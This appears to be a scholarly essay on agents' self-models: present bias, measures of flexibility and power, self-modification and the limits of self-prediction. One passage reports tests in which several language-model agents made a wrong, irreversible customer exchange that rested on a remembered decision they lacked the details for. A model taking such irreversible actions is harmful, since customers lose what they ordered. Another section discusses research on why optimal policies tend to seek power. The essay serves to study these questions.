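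Su and colleagues tested their method on 59 Atari video games, keeping the features that an existing network had already learned and retraining only its last layer. The new method and the comparison method each trained 16 versions, but only the new one used a penalty. It scored at least 10% higher in 16 games and between 1% and 10% higher in 19. It made little difference in 16 games and scored more than 1% lower in eight. Su and colleagues take the gains as evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice. That is plausible, since the features were fixed and both methods had several versions to choose from. But a penalty can also help by making training more stable, and in one game, Atlantis, stronger penalties lowered the scores.

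Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020), in *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*, address the mismatch by taking the agent's current values as given and looking for the policy that would come closest to making them true. In a task with two states, they found that Q-learning's estimates sometimes lay outside the range of values that real policies can have. When the agent instead acted on the policy that best matched its values, its behaviour changed more smoothly as it learned. They prove that this approach converges to the best policy when the agent stores its values in a table. When the agent approximates its values with a limited formula, the guarantee depends on how large the errors are.

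### When later preferences differ

An agent may also mispredict its choices because it will want something different when the time comes. Economists have studied this through present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use a simple model in which a person in period t values a stream of benefits and costs at

uₜ + β(uₜ₊₁ + uₜ₊₂ + … + u_T).

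Here uₜ is the utility, positive or negative, felt in period t, T is the last period, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The general model also has an ordinary discount rate, set to zero here. For a person with β = ½, anything in the future counts half as much as it would now. On Monday, this person prefers 13 on Sunday to 8 on Saturday, because both are in the future and are halved. On Saturday, the 8 counts in full and the 13 counts as 6.5, so the person prefers the 8.

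A naive planner doesn't foresee the reversal, so it assumes its later self will follow today's plan. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts what its later self will want. The two have the same preferences and differ only in their self-models.

#### A report to write

Suppose someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss a film that day. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The report brings the same later benefit whenever it is written, so only the value of the missed film matters. Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3.

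On the first Saturday, the naive planner compares a loss of 3 from writing the report now with a loss of 5 from writing it next week. It counts the later loss at half, as 2.5, so it plans to write the report next week. On the second Saturday, it compares 5 with half of 8 and puts the report off again. On the third, it compares 8 with half of 13 and waits again. It then has to write the report on the last Saturday, at a loss of 13.

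The sophisticated planner works backwards. It knows that on the third Saturday it would prefer to wait, because losing 13 a week later would count as only 6.5, less than the 8 it would lose at once. If it hasn't written the report by the second Saturday, it will therefore have to choose between losing 5 at once and losing 13 two weeks later, which also counts as 6.5, and it will write the report then. Knowing this, it waits on the first Saturday, because losing 5 a week later counts as only 2.5, less than the 3 it would lose at once. It writes the report on the second Saturday and loses 5. Because it predicted its own choices accurately, it loses 8 less than the naive planner.

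#### A film to choose

Now suppose the person has a ticket for just one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order. Someone without present bias waits for the last film and gets 13. The naive planner plans to do the same. It passes up 3 and then 5, because 13 in the future counts as 6.5. On the third Saturday it sees the film worth 8, because 8 is more than 6.5.

The sophisticated planner foresees that it would give in on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, it would therefore choose between 5 now and 8 later, which counts as 4, and would take the 5. It foresees this too, so on the first Saturday it compares 3 now with 5 later, which counts as 2.5, and takes the 3. It ends up with the worst film even though all its forecasts are correct.

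O'Donoghue and Rabin judge these outcomes from a long-run view that weights every week equally. They acknowledge that such comparisons are debatable when a person's preferences conflict over time. In this example, though, the naive planner does better even by the biased preferences of the first Saturday, when 8 in two weeks is worth 4 and the sophisticated planner gets 3.

#### When foresight helps

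In this model, a sophisticated planner never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences, because it expects less from waiting. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the sophisticated planner always does at least as well in the long run when the cost comes before the benefit. When the reward comes first, it may do better or worse. It does better, for instance, if acting early avoids a later temptation with an even larger delayed cost.

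Even a slight present bias can lead to a large loss. Suppose β = 0.9 and a reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% a week for 30 weeks. The naive planner waits until week 29 and gets about 14.4. The sophisticated planner values next week's reward at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of today's, so it predicts that it would take the reward in week 29. It would therefore also take it in week 28, and so on back to the first week, when it gets 1. If the same numbers instead measure the effort a task requires, the naive planner puts the task off every week and has to spend about 15.9 at the end, while the sophisticated planner does it in week 2, when it takes 1.1.

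Foresight can also make a planner act too early when the burden comes before the benefit. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone who can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The later benefits are 12, 18 and 18, and the immediate burdens are 3, 8 and 13. Saturday is the best day, with a net gain of 10. The sophisticated planner knows that on Saturday it would put the paper off until Sunday, where the gain is only 5, so it writes a worse paper on Friday for a gain of 9. The naive planner writes on Sunday.

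In the card game, q stays the same whatever the agent believes about it, so correcting the forecast can only improve the first choice. But in these examples of present bias, the later selves also plan, and their choices depend on their own forecasts. Making the planner sophisticated in every week therefore changes π as well as π̂.

To separate the two effects, suppose the planner predicts correctly on the first Saturday but its later selves are naive. With the films, it knows it will hold out until the third Saturday and get 8. On the first Saturday this counts as 4, so it waits and does as well as the naive planner. With the report, it knows it would otherwise delay until it lost 13, so it writes the report at once and loses 3, less than the fully sophisticated planner. Its accurate forecast on the first Saturday does no harm in either case. The fully sophisticated planner does worse because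 its later selves also foresee their own weakness and act on that forecast.

Better self-prediction therefore does not always raise an agent's payoff, even when every forecast is correct. It is more useful when the agent can also bind its later self. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated planner would commit itself to the last film if it could, because a future payoff of 13 counts as 6.5, which is more than the 3 it would get from the film now showing. The naive planner would not give up anything for such a commitment, because it already expects to wait.

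## Estimating the options that one's own choices remove

A planner that commits itself to seeing the last of four films gives up the other three on purpose, but most choices remove options as a side effect. A chess program that sacrifices its rook loses the option of a draw, and someone who takes a job in one city turns down the offers in others. To judge whether a choice is worth the options it removes, an agent has to use its self-model to estimate what it will still be able to do afterwards.

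### What counts as open

Imagine a machine in a corridor with ten locked doors. Each lock shows a freshly generated puzzle and opens if the machine types in the answer within a minute. Every puzzle has an answer, so some sequence of key presses opens each door, and all ten rooms are physically reachable. With a suitable program, the machine's processor could solve seven of the ten types of puzzle in time, so seven rooms are reachable by an executable policy. The program now installed can solve only four types, so the machine will only ever enter those four rooms, and its instructions determine which.

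The number of open rooms is therefore ten, seven or four, depending on how they are counted, and an event can reduce one count without reducing another. If the machine seals the three hardest doors, it loses three physically reachable rooms but none that it could have entered. If it overwrites its solver for one of the four types it can handle, all ten rooms remain physically reachable and seven remain within reach of some program for its processor, but the machine itself will now enter only three.

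The count of four is right for forecasting what this machine will achieve. The count of seven suits someone who could install a better program, and the count of ten suits someone who could send a faster machine. The narrowest count has a drawback for the agent's own planning because it omits good options that the agent never chooses. For example, the underconfident card player never starts with a diamond, so by the narrowest count it would lose nothing if someone took the diamonds away, even though it could win every game with them.

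### Measures of flexibility

Counting treats every room alike, whereas economists have asked how much an open option adds to the value of a later choice. David Kreps's 1979 theory of preference for flexibility concerns people who choose a menu now and a dish from it later, before they know what they will feel like eating. In this theory, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s),

where the sum runs over possible states of taste s, the maximum runs over the dishes x in A, and u(x, s) is the value of dish x in state s, weighted by how likely that state is. Suppose there are two equally likely moods. Steak is worth 10 in one and 2 in the other, while fish is worth 4 and 8. Either dish alone is worth 6 on average. A menu with both is worth 9, because the diner gets 10 in one mood and 8 in the other, so taking the fish off this menu costs 3.

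Taking the maximum means predicting that the later self will pick the best dish. A diner who will order at random gets 6 on average from either menu, so that diner loses nothing if the fish is removed. Kreps's theory also implies that adding dishes never makes a menu worse. The sophisticated planner with one film ticket is an exception, because it would prefer to have only the last film available.

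Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage if useful information will arrive later. Suppose that developing a valley will turn out to be worth either 10 more or 8 less than preserving it, with equal probability, and that the planner will learn which in a year. Developing now gains 1 on average. A planner that waits can develop only if the news is good and gains 5 on average, ignoring any loss from the delay. Developing now removes the chance to act on the news, which is worth 4, the difference between the two averages.

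This value also depends on what the later self will do. If the planner reads the news correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 5q − 4(1 − q), or 9q − 4. Developing now is worth more when q is below about 0.56. A planner that overestimates q may therefore give up too much to keep the valley open.

Another measure, empowerment, comes from information theory. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) defines it as the greatest amount of information that an agent's sequence of actions can carry about a later outcome. In a deterministic world with fixed starting conditions, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, so eight reachable outcomes give 3 bits. Removing any four of them lowers empowerment to 2 bits, whether or not the agent would ever have wanted them.

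Empowerment depends on what an agent could bring about, so it can be estimated without predicting what the agent will do. But it can stay high after an agent has lost the options that matter. In Csaky's example, a robot controls a light switch but doesn't know the state of a hidden latch. The robot's control over the light counts towards its empowerment even if its task depends only on the latch.

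Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, raise a different objection. In one case, two states give the same empowerment at every time horizon, but only one lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final stop independently. If one intermediate stop and one final stop carry rewards, the agent can collect both from that state, but from the other it may have to choose between them.

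Their own measure, POWER, averages over goals. To calculate it, one draws a reward for every state at random, works out how much an agent that plays optimally would earn from the present state, and repeats this for all the rewards that might have been drawn. With V* for the optimal value under reward function R and γ for the discount factor,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

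The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot affect, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent cannot leave has a POWER of ½. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighboring state and remain there has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the larger of two draws.

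The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the dead end is the only rewarded state, for instance, it has the highest possible POWER. Keeping more options open is also not always best. Turner and colleagues give a case in which one action leads to a POWER of ¾ and another to ⅔, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The first is a detour that keeps more end states within reach but delays the agent's arrival at some of them.

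### When later play is not optimal

POWER is calculated as if the agent will perfectly pursue whatever goal it turns out to have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give odd results. For example, one policy available to the reader is to buy the winning lottery ticket, which is physically possible and easy. But it would be wrong to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery, because the reader doesn't know which ticket to buy.

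In one example of the problem, an agent starts between two rooms and has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a third end state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trial and error will soon know how to reach the first, second and fifth end states, but it will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth.

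For agents like this, Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER that replaces optimal play with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. With uniform rewards and no discounting, the average best of n end states is n/(n + 1), which gives these values:

| Position | POWER with optimal play | POWER with the best known policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Left room | 2/3 | 2/3 |
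| Right room | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The standard measure favours the right room, but this agent can do more from the left one.

For a given set of goals, assuming optimal play can overstate a position's POWER for a bounded agent but never understate it, because no policy does better than the optimal one. Option loss is the difference in POWER between two positions, so its error can go either way. By the standard measure, entering the right room reduces POWER by 5/6 − 3/4, or 1/12, but this agent loses 3/4 − 1/2, or 1/4, which is three times as much. Entering the left room reduces POWER by 1/6 by the standard measure, but by only 1/12 for this agent.

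The assumption also matters for choices that look reversible. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. Suppose a robot walks through a door that closes behind it and opens from the inside only with a ten-digit code. If entering the code is a single action, the way back takes one step and the theorem applies, even though a robot that doesn't know the code can't get back out.

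The second version of POWER handles this case correctly, but to calculate it, the robot must know what it would do for each goal it might be given. It has to take that from its self-model, so an error in π̂ becomes an error in its estimate of its own power. An agent's POWER can also change with its knowledge while the world stays the same. At the starting point between the two rooms, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of ½. This rises to ¾ once it knows the way to three of the end states, and to 5/6 once it knows the way to all five.

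### Deleting a skill

Suppose a machine can free memory by deleting one of its two skills. Skill A is needed for three later tasks and skill B for one, and each task is worth 1. Deleting A brings an immediate gain of 2.5, and deleting B brings 2.1. The machine's self-model stores the number of skills and the average number of tasks per skill, which is two, but not which tasks need which skill.

The machine therefore expects to lose 2 from either deletion. It estimates a net gain of 0.5 from deleting A and 0.1 from deleting B, so it deletes A. But it actually loses 3 from deleting A, for a net loss of 0.5. Deleting nothing would have been better, and the best choice, deleting B, would have brought a net gain of 1.1, which is 1.6 more than the machine got.

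Everything in the self-model is true, since the machine has two skills with an average of two tasks each. If it deleted both, its forecast of a net gain of 0.6 would be exactly right. It errs only when it compares the two skills, because its self-model would be the same whether A had three tasks and B had one, or A had one and B had three.

If those two cases are equally common among machines with this record, a machine with no other information does best to delete A. It loses 0.5 in the first example and gains 1.5 in the reverse case, an average gain of 0.5, as forecast. A machine that looked up its task list before choosing would gain 1.1 in the first example and 1.5 in the reverse case, an average of 1.3. Looking up the list therefore adds 0.8 on average, an example of Arrow and Fisher's value of waiting for information. The machine can recognise this value only if it knows that its record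 covers both cases. If it takes the average to mean that each skill actually has two tasks, it sees no reason to look.

### The direction of the error

In this example, the machine underestimates the loss from deleting A by 1 and overestimates the loss from deleting B by 1. It chooses to delete A only because that brings the larger immediate gain. If the immediate gains were swapped, the machine would delete B, predicting a net gain of 0.5 and getting 1.5, so the same compressed self-model would make it underestimate the result of its choice.

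An agent can misjudge the options it loses by deleting a skill if its self-model omits options it has or includes options it doesn't. It underestimates the loss if it didn't know it had the skill, or if it expects to relearn the skill and can't. It overestimates the loss if it doesn't realize that the skill had already stopped working, or that it can do the same tasks with another skill.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella) compares several ways to model an agent that does not know everything that follows from its knowledge. Logicians did not design these models for options, but they apply to related errors. In awareness models, an agent can fail to know a fact that holds in every situation it considers possible, because it is unaware of the fact. A hidden option resembles such a fact. Other models let an agent consider logically impossible situations, much as a self-model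 can include an option that was never there.

An agent with no self-model is an extreme case of hidden options. Hibbard points out that the usual recursion for valuing actions cannot represent damage to the agent, so an agent that uses it cannot evaluate actions that would protect it. If a machine calculates on the assumption that it will always choose and act as well as it does now, its calculation leaves out the harm of losing the memory or processor it needs to do so.

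These cases show that a compressed self-model does not always understate option loss. They do not show that understating the loss is more common, either. A theorem about the average error would need assumptions about which states the self-model merges and how often each occurs.

#### Choosing between noisy estimates

Selection can introduce a bias that compression alone does not. Suppose two actions bring the same immediate gain and have the same true option loss, but the agent's estimate of each value is too high or too low by 1, independently and with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average. The agent chooses the action that looks better. With probability ¾, at least one estimate is too high, and the agent overestimates its chosen action by 1. With probability ¼, both are too low, and it underestimates its chosen action by 1. On average it overestimates the chosen action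 by

¾ × 1 − ¼ × 1 = 0.5.

Since the agent knows the immediate gains exactly, it underestimates the options it is about to lose by the same amount. The bias grows with the number of actions. With three equal actions it is 0.75, and with ten it is about 0.998, because at least one of the ten estimates is almost certain to be too high.

The size of the bias depends on how the errors are related. If both estimates always have the same error, choosing between them introduces no bias. If one is always too high when the other is too low, the chosen action is always overestimated by 1. The bias also disappears if one action is better by more than 2, because the errors then can't change the choice.

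The bias also does not affect a machine whose estimate is the correct average over all the cases its record merges. In the skill example, with the two cases equally common, the machine always deletes A and gets 0.5 on average, as it expected. Its estimate stays the same while the truth varies, so choosing the larger estimate does not favor overestimates. In the example with two noisy estimates, the truth is fixed and the estimates vary, so the larger one is more likely to be too high. A real self-model may have both kinds of error. Bias is a particular concern if an agent uses a few noisy simulations of itself to estimate what it would lose by choosing each option, and then accepts the most attractive result without adjusting it.

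### Agents that modify themselves repeatedly

Deleting a skill is a form of self-modification, and an agent may modify itself many times. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that, under suitable assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility perfectly loses nothing from being able to change itself. It foresees the consequences of each change and judges them by its current goals.

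In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect. At each step in their model, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses both an action and the policy it will use next. They call the agent an ε-optimizer if its expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible.

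For an agent that can replace its policy, being an ε-optimizer at the start is a weak guarantee about the distant future. Suppose that by step t it will have adopted a policy that loses δ from then on. Viewed from the first step, this loss counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. Because the agent's total loss at the start is at most ε,

γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, so δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

The limit on the later loss therefore grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could earn. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at step 11 and about 1 at step 23. By step 45 it has reached the maximum of 10, so even an agent that earns nothing from then on would satisfy the guarantee. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose loss comes within a factor of γ of this limit.

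The guarantee also holds only on average, so an agent can give up all later utility in an unlikely case. In an example adapted from theirs, an agent with the same ε and γ adopts a policy that earns nothing after an observation that has probability 0.01 at the first step. The agent loses 9 units of discounted utility if the observation occurs, but the expected loss is only 0.09, so the agent is still an ε-optimizer.

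The losses do not grow in this way if the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong information about its utility function, its environment or the right discount factor. For example, if its utility function is never wrong by more than ε, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at every step. Such an agent keeps choosing policies that are optimal by its nearly correct standards, so it never makes a change that is worse by those standards.

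A faulty self-model is hard to place in either group. In this framework, an agent's beliefs are about what it will perceive, so the listed errors of knowledge don't include a wrong forecast of its own policy. Such a forecast would probably lead to a suboptimal choice, which is the kind of error that can grow. The machine that deletes skill A makes such a choice, and it may make another if it plans its next deletion with the same kind of record.

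Tětek and colleagues do not assume that an agent knows its own ε. They note that knowing it might not protect the agent, because reasoning about ε would be subject to the same errors as any other reasoning. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own limits would be more reluctant to change itself.

The result describes a worst case, in which the agent can change itself without restriction at any time and nobody corrects it. It does not imply that a typical agent would deteriorate so quickly. It also matters most to someone who gives the distant future more weight than the agent does, since the total loss is at most ε by the agent's own initial standards.

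### Losing a goal without knowing it

An agent can make its own goals unreachable without modifying itself. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) studies programs that delegate work to an AI system which can pursue a goal by itself and may alter files, databases or other parts of its environment. Let R(e) be 1 if some finite sequence of actions leads from state e to the goal, and 0 otherwise. An action causes goal loss if it takes the environment from a state with R = 1 to a state with R = 0. For example, deleting the only copy of a file that the task requires causes goal loss.

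Wang points out that the AI system and the program that calls it may both be unable to determine R while running. They might not know all the effects of an action, or they might lack the time to search for a way back. The definition specifies when the goal is lost, but it doesn't give the agent a test it can apply before acting.

The definition also counts options as broadly as possible, because R(e) is 1 if any sequence of actions would work, including one the agent would never find. If we treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, the win is still reachable after the rook sacrifice, so goal loss occurs only later, when the program plays a move that puts the win out of reach. But a program certain to miss one of the ten moves already lost its chance of winning when it made the sacrifice. An agent that avoided only goal loss in Wang's sense would not recognize the sacrifice as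 dangerous.

As with errors in xiangqi, the probability of keeping a goal within reach is the product of the probabilities of keeping it at each step. Let πₜ be the probability of losing the goal at step t, given that it was still within reach before then. If the risk is a constant 1% per step, the goal survives 100 steps about 37% of the time, and the probability that it survives forever is zero. Wang shows that the probability of surviving forever is above zero only if every πₜ is below 1 and the sum of all the risks is finite. If the risk starts at 1% and falls in proportion to 1/t², the goal has about a 98% chance of never being lost. Even a small constant error rate is therefore too high for an agent that must keep a goal within reach forever.

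Retrying does not remove the risk if each attempt could do irreversible damage. Suppose an agent must complete several stages, and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability p, puts the goal permanently out of reach with probability π, and otherwise changes nothing, so the agent can try again. It gets through each stage with probability p/(p + π). If p = 0.5 and π = 0.05, it completes ten stages about 39% of the time. If p falls to 0.2 and π stays the same, it completes them only about 11% of the time, because it makes more attempts at each stage. An agent that overrates its own skill will therefore underestimate its risk of losing the goal, even if it knows exactly how dangerous each attempt is.

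### Acting without a record of past choices

An agent also needs some record of the options it has already used up. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested language models with and without such a record in the game of Battleship, where a player fires at squares on a grid to hit hidden ships. Firing at a square uses it up, so a second shot there is wasted. The models played over several turns, and the test either kept their own earlier shots in the memory it carried between turns or removed them.

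| Model | Repeated shots, with record | Repeated shots, without record | Hits per game, with record | Hits per game, without record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.5% | 91% | 6.75 | 0.38 |
| Sonnet | 0.5% | 77% | 7.38 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 42% | 2.75 | 2.60 |

Without the record, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models fired mostly at squares they had already used. A search for phrases such as "can't recall what I've fired" found no turn in which either model's output mentioned the problem. Llama, a much smaller model, repeated squares less often and hit more ships than either.

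Kwon suggests that, without the record, the stronger models kept replaying the same opening. Opus fired at an average of only 2.8 different squares per game, compared with 16.5 for Llama. A player that knew it would remember nothing could do better by firing at random, since a fixed rule with no memory would send every shot to the same square. The comparison between models is uncertain, however, because the stronger models were also set up to choose more predictably and each model played only eight boards per condition.

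The test shows how models act when someone withholds the record of their choices. It does not show that they would have lost track of their shots on their own, and Kwon did not ask them to estimate how many squares were left. Still, repeated shots have the same effect as an invented option, because the model acts as though a square were available when its own earlier choice has already used it.

In another of Kwon's tests, the mistake could change a customer's order. The models acted as customer-service agents on 12 cases from an existing benchmark. Their memory kept a wrong decision about an exchange but omitted the information behind it. When they could transfer the case to a human, the four most capable models made the wrong exchange at most 7% of the time. When they could not, Grok 4.3 made it 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 79% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 47%. Claude Opus 4.8 made it only 4% of the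 time. It refused in at least 75% of runs, saying that the exchange was irreversible and that it lacked the details behind the decision.

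## When knowing the prediction changes the choice

The forecasting errors described so far come from details that a self-model leaves out. A forecast can also fail because the agent learns of it and reacts. A diner who hears that he will order the fish may order the steak to prove otherwise. Using a more detailed model of his tastes would not help if he hears the new forecast too.

### Doing the opposite

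*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Such a box is easy to build, and nobody can give it a correct prediction.

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) describe a predictor that must print a prediction P, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time. A second system later performs an action A, also 0 or 1, and the prediction is correct if P = A. But the second system sees P before it acts and always does the opposite, so A = 1 − P. A correct prediction would therefore need P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

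More knowledge doesn't help the predictor. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the action will be 1, but if the predictor printed 1, the action would be 0. More speed doesn't help either, because the prediction is due at a fixed time and the other system still has time to react.

An agent can run into the same problem without hearing from anyone else, by running a program that predicts agents. Let Q be any such program. It takes an agent's code and a description of its situation, and returns 0 or 1. A programmer can build an agent D that does the following:

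1. D obtains its own code, which the recursion theorem makes possible.
2. D runs Q on this code and on its present situation.
3. If Q returns 0, D does 1. If Q returns 1, D does 0.

If Q returns an answer, the answer is wrong. If Q never returns one, D never acts, and Q has failed to report that. This diagonal argument proves that no program correctly predicts every agent that can consult it.

This does not prove that D is unpredictable. If Q always returns an answer, another program can predict D by running Q and reversing the result. That program also has a contrarian, but it is a different agent from D. Similarly, a bystander who sees the prediction fed into Ismael's box knows which light will flash, as long as she keeps her own forecast out of the box.

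In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven concluded from a similar case that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a simple machine can also act contrary to a prediction, even though its action is fully determined. They argue that an observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything in it, but a predictor inside it can't. The bystander's case shows that a predictor inside the universe can still get this particular action right, but it fails when it has to reveal its prediction to a system that will then do something else.

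The argument also doesn't apply to agents that ignore forecasts. A chess program that reads a forecast of its next move and then plays the move it rates highest may well play the forecast move. Even a contrarian's self-model can be partly accurate, since the contrarian can know that it will do the opposite of whatever it predicts. But it can't use that knowledge to make a correct prediction that it consults before acting.

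### Contradiction before a deadline

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses diagonal arguments to explain why people feel that their decisions are open until they make them. He represents each decider as a numbered program that receives a decision problem, also coded as a number, and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. An extension of Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem shows that no program can work out what every decider will do with every problem.

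Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd adds the rule that failing to answer within a set number of steps counts as no. A program can then predict every decision by running the decider until the deadline. The remaining question is whether a general method can always find the answer as quickly as the decider does.

The argument uses a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. If some method could fill in any entry within the deadline, a decider g could take problem number k, find the entry in row k and column k, and give the opposite answer, also within the deadline if we ignore the time needed to reverse the entry. Since g is a decider, it has its own row, and the entry in row g and column g is its answer to problem number g. But g must give the opposite of that entry, which is a contradiction, so any general method must sometimes take longer than the deadline. Lloyd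 takes this step from a 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns, who also showed that time of order T² is enough to compute g's answers when the deadline is T.

Suppose a decider has 1,000 steps to answer yes or no, and running out of time counts as no. If a predictor always answers within 900 steps, the decider has time to consult it and do the opposite. If the predictor needs 5,000 steps, a decider that tries to consult it runs out of time, and the predictor can correctly report a no. The limit therefore applies to general forecasting methods that are fast enough to influence the decision.

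Lloyd's proof is weaker than his conclusion that deciders can't know their decisions in advance without effectively simulating the whole process, which takes at least as much effort as deciding. It shows that a general method for predicting decisions must *sometimes* take longer than the decider, so shortcuts may still work in particular cases. One of his own examples involves such a shortcut. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew what he would order. Her prediction took much less work than his deliberation, and the theorem doesn't rule out his noticing the same pattern.

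The same gap affects the test in Lloyd's title. He asks whether you make decisions, whether you make them by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate, whether you can simulate your own behaviour at least in part, and whether you can predict your decisions beforehand. He writes that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. This follows only if the last question is about all of one's decisions, because someone who can predict most of them could honestly say so.

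### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derives a similar limit without assuming the predictor is a program. He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on this set. In each history, X gives the device's setup, including the question it has to answer, and Y gives its conclusion, 1 for yes and −1 for no.

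The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" The answer must be correct in every history in which the device has that setup.

Every device fails on some yes-or-no question, such as "Will your conclusion be no?" To answer correctly, the device would have to conclude yes exactly when it concludes no, which is impossible. A device that could infer its own conclusion could answer this question, so no device can infer itself, even if someone writes the correct answer into the setup. The definition doesn't mention time, so the limit also applies to devices that observe the present or record the past. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the limit holds even if the universe has only finitely many possible states, or if the device can compute things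 that no ordinary computer can.

Wolpert also proves that at most one of two distinguishable devices can infer the other. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If each could infer the other, some setup of the first would guarantee that it agrees with the second, so Y₁ = Y₂, and some setup of the second would guarantee that it contradicts the first, so Y₂ = −Y₁. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur in the same history, where Y₁ would have to equal −Y₁, which is impossible. Two agents that can set themselves up independently therefore can't both have an infallible way of foreseeing each other's conclusions.

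These results rule out only a guarantee of being right, so a device that can't infer a quantity may still be right about it in almost every history. Wolpert also shows that for any single quantity, some device infers it. A device can never infer its own conclusion, but an agent's later action is usually different from its present conclusion. A chess planner might correctly conclude today that it will castle on its next move. Inference becomes impossible again if the planner's conclusion influences the move and the planner is set on defying it.

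### Popper, MacKay and Ismael

Philosophers had reached similar conclusions by less exact arguments. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor cannot fully predict its own future, even in a deterministic world. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his paper. Two concern limits of storage. In effect, Popper argues that a machine can't describe its own act of describing or hold enough information about itself. The third draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. According to Popper, a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it has at that time. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the computer return an easily predicted error message whenever it receives a mathematical question.

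Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a person is not obliged to believe a prediction of their choice before they have made up their mind, even though an observer who kept silent might predict it correctly. Suppose a scientist examines someone's brain and correctly calculates that they will choose porridge over prunes. If the person hears this and believes it, their brain changes, and the calculation no longer describes it. The scientist could allow for the change, but hearing the revised prediction would change the brain again, and so on.

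Wolpert credits both philosophers with similar conclusions but dismisses their arguments as informal. He says control theory refutes MacKay's claim that a prediction can't take account of the effect of learning it, and engineers do design controllers that allow for the effects of their own outputs. MacKay's regress also doesn't arise for everyone. Someone who likes porridge and doesn't mind being predictable will still choose porridge after hearing the prediction, so the scientist has nothing to revise. But MacKay is still right that if the prediction comes true only because the person accepts it, they would have made no mistake by rejecting it.

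Ismael explains the conflict through cause and effect. A prediction represents a later event, but it is also an event itself, such as a printed word or a sound, and it can help cause or prevent what it represents. If the predictor has to reveal its answer to the contrary box, the box receives that answer before it acts, however much the predictor knows. Ismael compares this with a rocket imagined by the philosopher John Earman, which sends a probe into its own past unless a sensor has already detected the probe's arrival. In both cases, information about what will happen reaches a mechanism built to prevent it.

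This raises a puzzle about determinism, because the complete state of a deterministic universe fixes everything that happens later, including what the box does. Ismael answers that nothing inside the universe can have this information. However many facts a predictor collects, they can't rule out an influence that isn't among them. In special relativity, we can calculate the size of this gap in the predictor's information. A flash of light that is 200,000 kilometres away now will arrive in two-thirds of a second, so it could affect what an agent does one second from now, but the agent can't yet know about it.

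That rules out an infallible predictor of everything, but it does little to explain the box. A bystander who knows only the box's wiring and the prediction it received can tell which light will flash, but someone with the same knowledge who has to tell the box their prediction will fail. When an agent consults its own forecasts, forecasting an act can change what the agent does, which is a separate problem from missing information.

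### Three recent preprints

Three preprints from 2025 and 2026 claim further limits on prediction. They were posted without peer review, and only one gives a convincing argument.

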